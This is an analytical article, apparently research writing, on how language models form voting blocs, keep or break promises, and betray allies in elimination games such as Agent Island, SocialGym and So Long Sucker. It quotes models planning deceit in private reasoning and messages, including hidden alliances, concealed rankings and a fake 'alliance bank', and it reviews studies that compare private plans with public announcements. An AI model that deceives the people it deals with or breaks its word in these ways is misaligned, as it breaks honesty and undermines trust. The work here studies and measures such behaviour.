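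The result shows that talk helps players agree within a round, but it gives little evidence about whether the same players agree in the next one. In a hypothetical game of Survivor with two perfectly disciplined blocs of three, each bloc first votes against a member of the other, and the player who loses the tie-break has received three of five possible ballots. The larger bloc then removes the other two players, with three of four possible ballots and then three of three. Across the three rounds, 9 of 12 possible ballots, or 75%, named the departing player.

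That is slightly below the 78% that the models reached with discussion. A group with no blocs could score 100% if everyone agreed on a new target each round and allies turned on one another whenever the target changed. A high score is therefore equally compatible with lasting blocs and with a group that decides afresh each round.

### How to look for lasting blocs

To find lasting blocs, a researcher has to track who votes with whom. Del Giudice and colleagues developed a method for this in Exclusion, the cooperative game in which labels showed players one another's model family. Each player sends its latest vote to two others, with a short message. For every sender and recipient, the researchers calculated how often the recipient's next vote matched the vote it had received:

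w(i → j) = (times j then cast the vote i had sent) / (times i wrote to j and j was still playing in the next round)

The researchers calculated the ratio of the average for pairs with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels. They then shuffled the labels 1,000 times to see how often chance alone would give a ratio as large. When the labels showed the true families, the ratio was between about 3 and 4.7.

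Without labels, players in Exclusion did not group by family, although text from a model's own family was slightly more predictable to it than text from others. XTFR and PXBB may have voted alike because they were closely related, since Agent Island can seat two models from the same company in one game and the published extracts don't identify the models. The Exclusion result is some evidence against this, but players in Exclusion cooperate, while those in Agent Island compete.

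The method would need some changes for Agent Island, where comparing ballots within the same round would make more sense. In Exclusion, removing a player takes about two thirds of the votes, so a target often survives and other players can still join the vote against them in the next round. In Agent Island, a player leaves every round, and players cannot repeat a successful vote.

The players have no labels to sort them by, so a researcher would have to group them by the agreements in their private messages. The researcher would then compare pairs with an agreement to pairs without one, in the same round and after the same speeches. The comparison should leave out the last vote before the final, where a pact not to vote for each other is enough to force both partners to vote for the same player. To test whether blocs last, the researcher could check how often partners from one round still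 voted together two or three rounds later.

A single game can provide only weak evidence of a voting bloc. Seven players form 21 possible pairs. If the one pair with an agreement shares more targets than any other pair, randomly shuffling the players would still produce that result 1 time in 21 (4.8%), just under the usual 5% threshold. Pooling the 999 games of Agent Island would give a much clearer answer. Murphy lists whether groups of collaborating models emerge as a topic for later work.

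Comparing Elimination Games with and without private messages could show whether blocs depend on secrecy. lechmazur ran a version without private messages, in which players made only public statements, but published only the models' ranking. If players in that version voted for the same targets over several rounds as often as players who had private messages, they would not need secret deals to form a bloc.

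## Private promises and actual ballots

Language models in elimination games usually vote the way they have just told the other players they will. But the best figures on this come from public speeches rather than private promises, and they are less impressive than they look, because a player who voted at random would spare a declared ally about three times out of four.

### What a game log can hold

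A log can contain five kinds of evidence about a promise.

| Record | Who sees it during the game | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Private promise | The two players | Can contradict what either of them tells someone else |
| Public declaration | Every player | May be meant for rivals rather than for the ally it names |
| Private reasoning | Only the player | Is still text that the model wrote, not a direct view of how it decided |
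| Ballot | Only the voter, if the vote is secret | Gives no motive |
| Reason given with the ballot | Only the voter | May justify a choice that the model has already made |

Public and private records can contradict each other. *A Game of Bots* quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet telling a secret partner in the Elimination Game, "Our alliance stays strong privately, but we'll appear distant publicly". A researcher who read only the public statements would miss this alliance.

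Reading one private conversation may not be enough to reveal a player's plans either. lechmazur quotes DeepSeek R1 telling an ally that P6 had committed to their vote and that they should "keep P6 trusting until we pivot". The messages between DeepSeek R1 and P6 might have looked loyal.

### What counts as a broken promise

A promise here is a statement to another player about how the speaker will or won't vote. The speaker breaks it by casting a contrary ballot while the promise still applies and its conditions are met.

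Betrayal is narrower than breaking a promise, because it means voting against a player you had promised to spare or work with. If you promise Ann that you will vote against Ben, a vote against Cara breaks the promise, but a vote against Ann also betrays her.

This definition does not depend on intentions. A player who made a promise sincerely and then changed its mind has still broken it, while a liar may break no promise if someone else eliminates the victim first. The definition also covers only votes, so it excludes P1's showing P5 their private messages, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet called a betrayal and which may have been a breach of trust.

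Conditional promises are harder to judge. In the Agent Island game described earlier, XTFR's pacts allowed it to vote against a partner who was evasive, contradictory or chaotic. QSZX believed it and PXBB had agreed not to vote against each other in the third round, but PXBB voted against it. If the pact had no conditions, PXBB broke it. But PXBB said its dealings with FDDZ had similar exceptions, and if its pact with QSZX did too, PXBB could argue that QSZX's speech had released it.

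A promise means little if the player who made it also decides whether an exception applies. It would be fairer to show the partner's speech to readers who don't know how the ballot went and ask them whether it was evasive. The rate of kept promises can then be reported as a range to account for disputed cases. If players clearly keep 70 of 100 promises, clearly break 10 and claim an exception for the other 20, the rate is between 70% and 90%.

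Some deals include promises that can be kept only after the vote. Gemini 2.0 Flash offered to vote against P8 if P1 promised to tell the jury that Gemini had masterminded an earlier elimination. Gemini's vote can be checked in the same round, but whether P1 kept its promise can't be known until the end of the game.

Promises to several players may be impossible to keep together. Suppose n players remain and one of them promises every opponent a safe round. Its ballot has to break one of those n − 1 promises, so its kept rate is

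(n − 2)/(n − 1),

or 80% with six players, 75% with five and 67% with four. A player who votes at random spares any given opponent exactly as often. A kept rate equal to chance can therefore come from a player who ignores its promises or from one who makes the same promise to everyone.

It is better to count incompatible promises when a player makes them, because they may never show up in the ballots. A player can promise each of two allies the one other place in the final. If the other players vote out one of those allies, the player never has to choose between them.

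The final difficulty is deciding how long a promise lasts. ZJLW limited its first pact with XTFR to "this round", so a vote against XTFR in the next round would not have broken it. FDDZ noted before its next ballot that its second-round pact with PXBB was "unclear if it extends to Round 3". A cautious rule is to treat a promise with no stated end as covering only the next ballot. A researcher can then repeat the count, assuming that such promises last until a player withdraws them, and see how much the result changes.

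A mutual pact should also end when one side breaks it. But if ballots are secret, a player may wrongly believe its partner has broken the pact, and so become the first to break it.

### Declared allies in SocialGym

He and colleagues also checked whether speakers followed their own calls for a joint vote. In the same Survivor and Dead Last speeches, their labelling model, Qwen3.8-27B, also marked declarations of an alliance with a named player. The researchers compared each declaration or call with the speaker's next ballot. An alliance counted as kept if the speaker did not vote against the ally, and a call counted as kept if the speaker voted against the player named in the call.

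In the table, the range beside each ally rate is a 95% confidence interval calculated from the number of declarations.

| Model | Ally declarations checked | Ally spared | 95% interval | Calls checked | Call kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 322 | 98% | 96–99% | 319 | 92% |
| Gemma3-27B | 75 | 92% | 84–96% | 257 | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80 | 91% | 83–96% | 106 | 88% |
| Gemma3-12B | 74 | 91% | 82–95% | 170 | 88% |
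| GPT-4o-mini | 21 | 90% | 71–97% | 170 | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 103 | 85% | 77–91% | 289 | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 23 | 83% | 63–93% | 93 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46 | 83% | 69–91% | 175 | 62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18 | 83% | 61–94% | 182 | 82% |
| Gemma3-4B | 34 | 79% | 63–90% | 137 | 59% |
| Random voting | – | 73% | – | – | 25% |

For five of the ten models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma3-4B), the interval includes 73%, so their ballots are consistent with the models ignoring the alliance. The intervals are probably too narrow, because some declarations come from the same game and are not independent.

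To compare the two kinds of declaration, suppose a model deliberately honours a share h of them and votes at random the rest of the time. If random voting would keep a share c, then

kept rate = h + (1 − h)c, so h = (kept rate − c)/(1 − c).

For GPT-5-mini's allies, h is (0.98 − 0.73)/0.27, or about 93%. It is 70% for Gemma3-27B and only 22% for Gemma3-4B. The raw rates for the two Gemma models, 92% and 79%, greatly understate the difference between them.

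Across all ten models, players spared 92% of declared allies and kept 83% of their calls. However, h is about 69% for allies and 77% for calls, so calls, if anything, predicted the next ballot better than ally declarations did. GPT-5-mini made 40% of all ally declarations. Without it, the share of allies spared falls to about 87%, and h for allies falls to roughly 54%.

A model can break its call without betraying its allies. He and colleagues found that weak models broke their calls by voting for players nobody had named, which looks more like confusion than betrayal. When a strong model abandons its own call to join a more popular one, it may be helping its allies.

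The labels seem reliable enough for these comparisons. He and colleagues repeated the count with Claude Haiku 5.5 and with a program that looked for fixed sentence patterns, and the rates of kept promises stayed within two points. They also hand-checked 40 labels that Qwen3.8-27B had assigned and the program had missed, and confirmed 34. But the labelling model read each speech without the rest of the conversation, so it could miss a condition that the players had agreed on earlier.

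### Why these rates say little about private promises

The speeches come from the group discussion, which every player appears to hear. A player can declare an alliance there without the ally's consent, and doing so may harm the ally. In the Elimination Game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that P4 had exposed their alliance in public, "which feels risky". Players have reason to keep a valuable alliance secret, so declared alliances may not be typical of all alliances.

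GPT-4o was one of the stronger players, but the labels include only 23 of its ally declarations, compared with 322 for GPT-5-mini. It may have had few alliances or mentioned them less often, so a model's declarations may reveal little about its alliances.

A player is also likely to name as an ally an opponent it already prefers to keep, and to call for votes against one it already prefers to remove. Its next ballot would then match the declaration even if the declaration had no influence on it. A better comparison than random voting would be how often a player spares an opponent it prefers to keep but has not called an ally.

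Sparing an ally is also weak evidence of loyalty. A player can urge everyone else to vote against its ally, cast its own ballot elsewhere, and still count as having kept the alliance. He and colleagues checked only the next ballot, so a player who declares an alliance in the first round and votes against the ally in the third also counts as having kept it.

Private promises could be more or less reliable than public ones. They are easier to break because they have fewer witnesses, but they also tend to be more specific and to follow an actual agreement.

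### The buddy betrayal rate

In the Elimination Game, lechmazur defines the buddy betrayal rate as how often a model betrays any private chat partner. Voting against a partner counts as betrayal, whether or not the model had promised anything.

Chat partners are often not allies. Popular players can't talk to everyone, so some players end up with a partner they ranked low. A player may also want to talk to an opponent to get information or make a threat. Gemini 2.0 Flash told one player, "I'm voting you. I suggest you focus on saving yourself." If this was a private chat and Gemini voted as it said, the ballot would count as a buddy betrayal even though Gemini had told the victim beforehand. Mistral Large 2 also told P7 that the others should vote together to eliminate it, adding, "Sorry, P7."

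The measure also misses some broken promises. If two partners agree to vote against P3 and one votes against P5 instead, that partner has broken the promise without voting against a buddy.

The betrayal rate needs to be compared with chance, which rises as players are eliminated. If the rate counts only the partner from the current round, a random vote hits that partner with probability 1/(n − 1) when n players remain, or 14% with eight players and 50% with three. A player who voted randomly and had a partner in every round would have an expected betrayal rate of 17% over the first three rounds, but 27% over all six. Models that survive longer would therefore look more treacherous even if they behaved no differently. Counting partners from earlier rounds makes the problem worse, because a player who lasts long may have talked to nearly everyone who remains.

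The reasons players gave for these votes are more informative, because some describe real alliances. lechmazur quotes three from Llama 3.3 70B. In one, it voted out P2 because "our alliance has run its course". In another, it wrote that removing a close partner would stop that partner from turning against it. In the third, it voted out P4 because their private talks had made P4 aware of how it thought, so the talks that built the alliance had also made P4 more dangerous.

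lechmazur's summaries for other models mix this motive with self-defence. MiniMax-Text-01 voted against partners who were gaining influence, but also against partners it believed were plotting against it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet objected to partners who changed sides too often, as well as to those who might beat it in the final. If a partner really had turned on the voter first, the pact was already over and the vote was not a broken promise. The summaries don't separate suspicion from fact, so they cannot settle how often this happened.

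### Whether the player meant the promise

If a player promises P4 safety and then votes to eliminate P4, the ballot shows that the player broke its promise. To tell whether the player had planned to break it, a researcher also needs to know what the player intended when it made the promise.

| Plan when promising | Later ballot | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Spare P4 | Against someone else | Sincere promise, kept |
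| Spare P4 | Against P4 | Sincere promise, broken after a change of mind |
| Remove P4 | Against P4 | Planned betrayal |
| Remove P4 | Against someone else | Planned betrayal that the player dropped |

This follows a scheme that *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied to games with fixed payoffs rather than votes. In each of ten rounds, five players wrote a private plan, announced an action to the group, and then chose what to do. The models were GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In one of the six games, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal at the others' cost.

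When all five players were copies of the same model, how often they broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 broke 97% of its announcements in the Diner's Dilemma but 15% in a game where the group's reward depended on the member who worked least. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in that second game but 62% in a third, where somebody had to volunteer to take a loss. How often a model keeps its announcements in SocialGym is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave under other rules.

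Where models broke their announcements most often, they had already written in their private plans that they would do so in more than 90% of cases. But in the volunteering game, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements, and usually seems to have changed its decision after hearing what the others said. Both patterns could occur in an elimination game, where a player may plan a betrayal from the start or abandon an ally after a bad speech.

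Some of the broken announcements did no harm. In the Diner's Dilemma, copies of Llama kept announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, which left them all better off than if they had kept their word. A player in an elimination game could likewise announce a vote against someone and then not cast it.

Experience also changed behaviour. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma and only 6% in the second. The game revealed every action after each round, so players could see who had broken their word. Secret ballots hide much of this information, so a model in an elimination game has less to learn from and is less likely to be caught breaking a promise.

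When Shi and colleagues mixed different models in one group, some treated announcements as commitments and others treated them as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared immediately and lasted all ten rounds. This matters for elimination games, which usually include different models, because one player may treat "let's work together" as a promise when the player who said it does not.

An earlier experiment seems to contradict the finding that models plan their broken promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5-mini, in single rounds of the same six games. The models departed from their announcements in 57% of cases. GPT-5.1 then read the reasoning behind 20,428 of these departures. For most models, it usually found no sign that they had noticed they were breaking a promise.

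The most likely explanation is that the researchers had written the announcements themselves, so the models could treat a promise they had not chosen to make as one more fact about the game. In the later experiment, the models wrote their own announcements right after their plans. This may have encouraged planned deception, because each player had to state separately what it would do and what it would say. Normal conversation in an elimination game falls between these two setups, since players choose their own promises but nobody asks them to prepare a second version of their plans for the public.

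Private reasoning is limited evidence even when it is available. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes such logs as a record of the considerations a model wrote down before choosing, not as certain evidence of hidden mental states. The logs are still useful, because in that study players who could communicate wrote more about reassurance, following through and the danger of "betraying" an established pattern, and their behaviour changed as well.

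Researchers could run this kind of test on real ballots using Agent Island's logs, at least for the models whose reasoning the logs include. For each private promise, they could check whether the model's reasoning at the time included a plan to break it, and then look at the model's next ballot.

### Promises between human contestants

The book chapter on *Survivor* calls deception and betrayal pervasive on the show, but contestants could still keep most of their promises. If every contestant made 20 promises in a season and broke two, all of them would have betrayed someone, yet they would have kept 90% of their promises.

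Other game shows make promises easier to check. At the end of the British show Golden Balls, two finalists talk and then each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" the jackpot. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, they get nothing. A finalist who promises to split and then steals has broken a promise, with no doubt about conditions, other allies or how long the promise was meant to last.

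Such a promise is not directly comparable to an alliance in SocialGym. A finalist choosing at random would keep a promise to split half the time, while a random voter in SocialGym spares an ally 73% of the time. A 73% rate would therefore give an h of 46% for finalists keeping promises to split, but zero for voters sparing allies. The finalists are also making their last decision, with real money at stake and no later vote in which the other player could retaliate. In SocialGym, speakers make most of their declarations before votes that they expect to be followed by more votes, when an ally is still useful.

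## Betrayal in the final rounds

A voting bloc with more members than there are places in the final must eventually vote out some of its own. The member who would go first should defect well before the final, while enough outsiders remain to help. Language models sometimes make this argument to one another during a game, but nobody has published counts of when they betray their allies.

### When the fourth member should defect

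Suppose seven players remain in a game with two finalists, and A, B, C and D have formed a bloc against X, Y and Z. A and B plan to reach the final together, while C ranks third in the bloc and D fourth. If the bloc holds, it votes out X, Y and Z. Then A, B and C vote out D, before A and B vote out C.

D could instead join the outsiders in voting against A, and so could C. In the table, the first number in each result counts the votes of outsiders and defectors, and the second counts the votes of loyal members.

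| Players left | Outsiders left | D defects alone | C and D defect together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 4–3 | 5–2 |
| 6 | 2 | 3–3 | 4–2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2–3 | 3–2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1–3 | 2–2 |

With seven players left, D's vote is enough to remove A. With six, it only forces a tie, and with five, D loses the vote. D's best chance to remove A is therefore at seven, with four more eliminations to follow before the final. By the time the others turn on D, no outsiders are left for D to join.

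In general, if k members defect from a bloc of b when n players remain, they and the outsiders have n − b + k votes against b − k. They win when

k > b − n/2.

Each outsider the bloc removes lowers n, the number of remaining players, by one, so the bloc becomes harder to break from inside. A larger bloc is safer from the start, since breaking a bloc of five among seven players takes two defectors. But three of its members cannot reach the final, compared with two in a bloc of four.

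C can safely wait longer than D to defect, as long as D is still there to help. With five players left, C, D and the last outsider can outvote A and B. D takes a risk by waiting for that vote, because D's defection fails if C stays loyal.

The value of a 3–3 tie with six players left depends on the rules. In Agent Island, A has an even chance of surviving. In the Elimination Game, if a second vote also ties, the tied player with more votes so far in the game leaves. That would be A if the outsiders had voted against A in the previous round and the bloc's new target had received no earlier votes. In Dead Last, three votes out of six are not a strict majority, so nobody would leave.

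Even the 4–3 vote could fail, because all three outsiders have to believe D and choose the same target. If one of them votes for someone else, the result is another tie. Even if the vote succeeds, D's position may not improve much, because the outsiders also have only two places in the final and may rank D last. GPT-4o raised this problem in the Elimination Game, asking for "assurance that I'm not just setting myself up for next elimination".

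### Why players form blocs that must break

Backward induction seems to rule out such a bloc. If everyone knows the ranking, D can foresee what will happen when four players are left, so D defects when seven are left. A, B and C can predict this, so they have no reason to rely on D. D's new partners face the same problem in their own group. The only alliance that doesn't have to break before a two-player final is a pair, and even a pair may split if one member would rather face someone else.

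Blocs form anyway partly because players rarely know the ranking. Suppose a four-player bloc in a seven-player game holds until it has removed the outsiders, and its members then have equal chances. Each member wins 25% of the time, compared with 14% for each player in a game without blocs and 0% for a player outside the bloc.

D might suspect that the other three have already agreed to drop it. If the probability of this is s, staying gives D a (1 − s)/4 chance of winning. If D can defect successfully and then has an equal chance among the remaining six players, defecting gives it 1/6. Staying is better when

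(1 − s)/4 > 1/6,

which is true when s is below one third. If the defection made D so distrusted that its chance fell to 1/12, D should stay unless s was above two thirds. A bloc can therefore survive a good deal of suspicion, and A and B have every reason to keep C and D unsure of their places.

Players also need immediate protection. A loyal bloc of four carries all its members through the next three votes, whereas a player survives three rounds of random voting only 57% of the time. D may accept a bad position in the final four because the alternative is immediate elimination. The extra rounds also give D time to find a better partner or persuade C to defect with it.

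The leaders, A and B, have some reason to keep their promises to C and D even when they no longer need those allies' ballots, because C and D will have two of the five jury votes if A and B reach the final. D may also hesitate to defect, because A would join the jury if the defection succeeded.

### A theory of coalitions that can stop

Some coalitions hold together because any member who helped expel another would be in danger next. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, builds a theory on this idea for societies in which a powerful group can remove others and nobody can make a binding promise. Each person has a fixed amount of power, and the members of the surviving coalition share the resources in proportion to it. Those removed get nothing and cannot return.

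In the majority-rule version, a group can take over if it has more than half of the remaining power. A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that could take over and would itself be self-enforcing.

In a group of three people with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two could remove the third. But once two are left, the stronger can remove the weaker, so the weaker member of any pair would regret joining it. The coalition of three is self-enforcing because no pair within it is.

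Players in an elimination game have one vote each, so nobody in a pair has a majority. The definition then gives a different pattern:

- Two players are self-enforcing, because neither can remove the other.
- Three are not, because two can remove the third and then stay together.
- Four are, because the only majority smaller than four is three, and a group of three would shrink to two.
- Five, six and seven are not, because in each case four players can remove the rest and stop.
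- Eight are, because a majority needs at least five players, and no group of five, six or seven is self-enforcing.

Applied to seven players, the theory predicts a bloc of four that removes the other three and then stops. D is safe in this bloc because of C. If C helped A and B to remove D, A and B could remove C next, so C refuses. (When power differs slightly from person to person, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on.)

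This reasoning fails in most elimination games because the players are not allowed to stop eliminating each other. When A, B, C and D are the last four, someone must leave. C can no longer protect D by refusing to vote and has to join D against A or B, which produces a 2–2 tie if A and B also vote together. The theory also assumes that every surviving member gets a share of the prize, so D would be content to remain one of four. In a winner-takes-all game, D gains nothing from surviving unless it goes on to win.

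Dead Last is closer to the theory, since a vote without a strict majority removes nobody and the survivors can share the points. But the game continues until three players remain, and players with equal votes would not choose a group of three because two of them could remove the third if the rules allowed another vote.

The theory also can't account for a jury, since removed players keep no influence in it. It assumes that everyone knows how much power the others have, whereas players in these games have to guess who belongs to which bloc. The theory is most useful here for showing that when eliminations are forced, a weak member can no longer count on a slightly stronger one to stop the removals.

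### How models argue about dropping an ally

In the Elimination Game messages that lechmazur published, models outside a bloc often try to make its weaker members worry about their rank. The reasoning variant of Claude 3.7 Sonnet warned that a four-player alliance was bound to fracture because "Someone must be fourth in that hierarchy". In another message, it told P4 that one member of P4's trio would become expendable after the next elimination, and asked whether P4 was sure it would be someone else.

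The same model also hid a ranking from an ally, P2. It told another partner that it would prefer to reach the final with them and suggested working with P2 "without revealing that preference yet". P2 would then have been in C's position without knowing it.

DeepSeek R1 was concerned about the vote count. It told its allies to maintain a "4-2 majority," which one defector would have turned into a tie, and asked whether any of them were hesitating.

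Claude 3.7 Sonnet called P8 its closest ally throughout the game but planned to break the alliance because P8 was too strong to face near the end. Elsewhere, it cited the risk that the eliminated players would prefer P7 to itself and suggested that another player join it in targeting P7. Both are cases of threat elimination aimed at an ally. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also tried to recruit a player against P2, its own longtime ally, by telling that player that the alliance put them at risk in the final three and offering to help vote P2 out.

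Some models present betrayal as a way to impress the jury. *A Game of Bots* quotes Claude 3.7 Sonnet urging Claude 3.5 Sonnet to vote out P7 and so change its image from "loyal partner to strategic mastermind". This may have been flattery, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wanted the vote.

Some alliances in the messages hold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet assured one ally that they would reach the final together and said it would respect the jury's decision. This promise is easier to keep than one made to a bloc of four, because two allies can reach the final without voting against each other.

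These examples show that models from early 2025 could identify an ally as dangerous to keep because of its strength or its place in a bloc, but not how often they acted on that judgment. A model may also threaten a betrayal that it never carries out.

Models sometimes deny this motive. In the Agent Island game described earlier, PXBB helped to remove ZJLW with three players left, then assured the jury that it had not acted on "jury threat" talk. PXBB wanted the jury's votes, so it had a reason to say this whether or not it was true.

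### Counting betrayals by round

No one has published a count of how often models betray their allies in each round of these games. lechmazur charts betrayals by model and by victim. He et al. combine alliance declarations from all rounds of SocialGym, and Murphy analyses only the jury's votes in Agent Island.

The SocialGym figures put an upper limit on late betrayal by GPT-5-mini, which broke about 2% of its 322 alliance declarations, or no more than eight. If it made 80 of those declarations with four players left, and all the broken ones were among them, its betrayal rate at that stage would be at most 10%, compared with 33% for random voting. But a trio can reach the end of both SocialGym games without betraying anyone, so neither game tests what GPT-5-mini would do at a vote where a trio has to split.

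A researcher could calculate a betrayal rate for each round from the private messages and ballots in Murphy's public logs. Before each vote, the researcher would list the pacts still in force, with any conditions, then divide the number that players broke with their ballots by the number they could have broken. A mutual pact would count twice, once for each player who could break it.

As with lechmazur's buddy betrayal rate, the yardstick for each round is what random voting would give.

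| Players left | Ballots in 999 games | Random betrayal rate |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6,993 | 17% |
| 6 | 5,994 | 20% |
| 5 | 4,995 | 25% |
| 4 | 3,996 | 33% |
| 3 | 2,997 | 50% |

Suppose players broke 10% of their pacts with seven players left and 25% with three. The betrayal rate would have more than doubled, but it would have fallen from 60% to 50% of the rate expected from random voting.

In the last vote, a player that has pacts with both remaining opponents must break one, as XTFR did when it voted out ZJLW. This vote shows which partner the player preferred to keep, but not how willing it was to betray one. Researchers should count these cases separately from those in which a player had a pact with only one opponent and could have honoured it.

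Older alliances may also be more reliable than new ones. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015) studied online games of Diplomacy, a strategy board game in which players form long alliances and can attack their allies. It defined a betrayal as a hostile act against a friend. The probability that a friendship ended was 35% after two seasons (the game's turns), but 23% for pairs who had helped each other for ten seasons or more. The difference is probably due in part to weak friendships ending early.

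In an elimination game, pacts can only be old late in the game. A pact's age might make betrayal less likely, while the approaching final might make it more likely. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing pacts of different ages with the same number of players left. For example, when four players are left, some pacts date from the first round and others from the round just played.

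A researcher could calculate how many members of each bloc would have to defect to overturn its majority, which would allow a more precise test than looking for a general rise in betrayal. If players understand this arithmetic, lone defections should be most common when one defector is enough, even early in the game. A betrayal by the leading pair should come later, after the outsiders have gone. A single betrayal rate for each round would mix these two kinds.

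Other games offer indirect evidence on whether models respond to an approaching end. 404 Media's *Gemini Is Strict and Punitive While ChatGPT Is Catastrophically Cooperative, Researchers Say* describes tests in which models repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with an opponent or defect. As the end becomes more likely, a player who defects has less future cooperation to lose. Yet OpenAI's models gave less and less weight to the game's length as its end became more likely. A player using backward induction would do the opposite, though in an elimination game a player may also stay loyal to keep an ally's vote.

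### Planned betrayal in So Long Sucker

So Long Sucker is an older game that also forces alliances to end. According to *So Long Sucker* (2024), Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik developed it in 1950, and it reflected Nash and Shubik's belief that people always look out for their own interests. Four players take turns placing coloured chips on piles. A player captures a pile by placing a chip that matches the one below it. Anyone who runs out of chips must get help from another player or leave the game. The last remaining player wins, even with no chips.

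The game in *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* has no ballots or jury, but players need one another to survive and only one can win. Language models played 162 games of it in January 2026. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-OSS 120B, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 32B played one another in 146 of them, and four copies of Gemini played the other 16. The models made 15,736 decisions and sent 4,768 messages. They could also use a "think" tool to write notes that their opponents did not see.

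In 107 cases from the experiment, a model's private notes contradicted what it told the others. In one, Gemini planned to ally with Blue to eliminate Yellow and then betray Blue, but it publicly told Yellow that they could work together and both win. Gemini planned both betrayals in advance, as the leader of a voting bloc might do with its lower-ranked members.

If each case involved one message, the 107 cases make up about 2% of all messages. This is a poor estimate of how often the models lied, because GPT-OSS never used the think tool in the 146 mixed games and so left no notes for its messages to contradict. According to the write-up, GPT-OSS produced plausible promises without keeping track of the truth. The unused tool is weak evidence for this, since GPT-OSS is a reasoning model and can work through a decision without it. Shi and colleagues avoided the problem of missing notes in their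 repeated games by making every player write a private plan before each announcement.

Gemini's most elaborate deception was what it called an "alliance bank". It promised to hold other players' chips and return them later, then announced that the bank had closed. The phrase came up 23 times in games against the other models and never in games between copies of Gemini. The copies instead referred 377 times to a "rotation", in which they took turns fairly.

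This suggests that Gemini adapted its behaviour to its opponents, though phrase counts do not show when the copies finally turned on one another. The write-up also reports that each copy won about a quarter of the games. This is not evidence of cooperation, because four copies of one model would win about equally often even if they constantly betrayed one another.

### Problems with the So Long Sucker experiment

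The main result of *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* was that Gemini did badly in short games and very well in long ones. With three chips per player, Gemini won 9% of games and GPT-OSS won 67%. With seven chips, the original version reported that Gemini won 90% and GPT-OSS won 10%, but an expanded version changed these figures to 70% and 20%.

*SLS-Bench v1*, a ranking based on the same project, reports that these win rates come from 43 games with three chips, 20 with five and only 10 with seven. Gemini's 70% is therefore seven wins out of ten, with a 95% confidence interval from about 40% to 89%. Even so, a rise from four wins in 43 games to seven in ten is unlikely to be luck. Deception may not have caused it, since a longer game also rewards planning and keeping track of the chips.

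The totals are also inconsistent. The three groups add up to 73 games, half of the 146 reported. The expanded version adds 605 games with human players to those 146 and reports a total of 698, but the correct sum is 751. *SLS-Bench v1* calls the rankings "not rigorous" because the models did not all face the same opponents under the same conditions.

In a comment on the LessWrong post *So Long Sucker*, a reader who tried the game reported that Kimi K2 kept inventing who held which chips and claimed that the reader had eliminated players who were still in the game. The reader also thought the other models were too weak to give Gemini a real contest. If a player does not understand the position, its broken promises may be mistakes rather than betrayals. A model this confused is also easy to deceive, so Gemini's success against it may be weak evidence of how Gemini would do against a competent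 opponent.

Confused opponents also make it harder to interpret the counts of what the write-up calls gaslighting phrases. "You're hallucinating" was counted 36 times, but it would be a fair thing to say to a player who invented captures. In the games with humans, "as promised" accounts for 1,000 of the 1,245 phrases counted. A player could just as easily say this after keeping a promise, so each use needs to be checked against what the player had promised and then did.

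In the 605 completed games between one person and three models, the person won 88%. The expanded write-up attributes this partly to the models attacking one another. When a model captured a pile, it targeted another model 86% of the time. Random choice would give about 67% with all four players left, and 50% with the person and two models left. The models therefore targeted the person less often than random choice would, although the person was the player most likely to win.

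## How eliminated players choose the winner

Every vote before the final turns a rival into a juror, so a player can lose the final because of how it got there. Judging by their final speeches, language models expect jurors to reward honesty and loyalty. But the clearest statistical result on how jurors actually vote is that, in Agent Island, they favour finalists made by the same company as themselves, even though the game hides which model each player is.

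### Why it matters who casts the last vote

The first American season of Survivor, in 2000, came down to Richard Hatch, Kelly and Rudy. In the last challenge, they had to keep a hand on a pole for as long as they could. The winner would choose which of the other two to face before a jury of seven. After two and a half hours, Hatch let go on purpose. The blog post *The economics of Survivor* (2017) quotes the economist Dean Karlan on why this was the right move. Rudy was Hatch's ally and would have beaten anyone in the final.

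| Who wins the challenge | Who leaves | What follows for Hatch |
|---|---|---|
| Hatch | Rudy | Rudy resents the broken alliance and votes for Kelly |
| Hatch | Kelly | Hatch faces Rudy and loses |
| Rudy | Either | Rudy wins the final |
| Kelly | Rudy | Rudy still votes for Hatch |

Kelly won the challenge and removed Rudy, and Hatch won the final 4–3 with Rudy's vote. The other six jurors had split evenly, so if Hatch had removed Rudy himself and lost his vote, he would probably have lost the final 3–4. Moore and Stearns (2000), in *Law and Economics of Survivor*, use the season to argue that strategic play is worthwhile when the stakes are high. They call Hatch's withdrawal a "well disguised defection" from his alliance with Rudy (quoted in *The law and economics (and game theory) of Survivor*, 2018).

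Players in Agent Island can rarely copy this trick. When three players remain and nobody is immune, a player is eliminated either by receiving two votes or after a three-way tie. The two votes must come from both future finalists, so the new juror has reason to resent each of them. After a tie, only one finalist has voted against the juror.

A juror may still blame one finalist more, for example because only that finalist had promised to spare it. Suppose you, Nora and Omar are left, and Nora and Omar are voting against each other, so your vote decides which of them leaves. An impartial juror would vote for you over Omar with probability 0.9 and over Nora with probability 0.5. With five impartial jurors, you would win 99% of finals against Omar and 50% against Nora, so Nora is the obvious player to remove.

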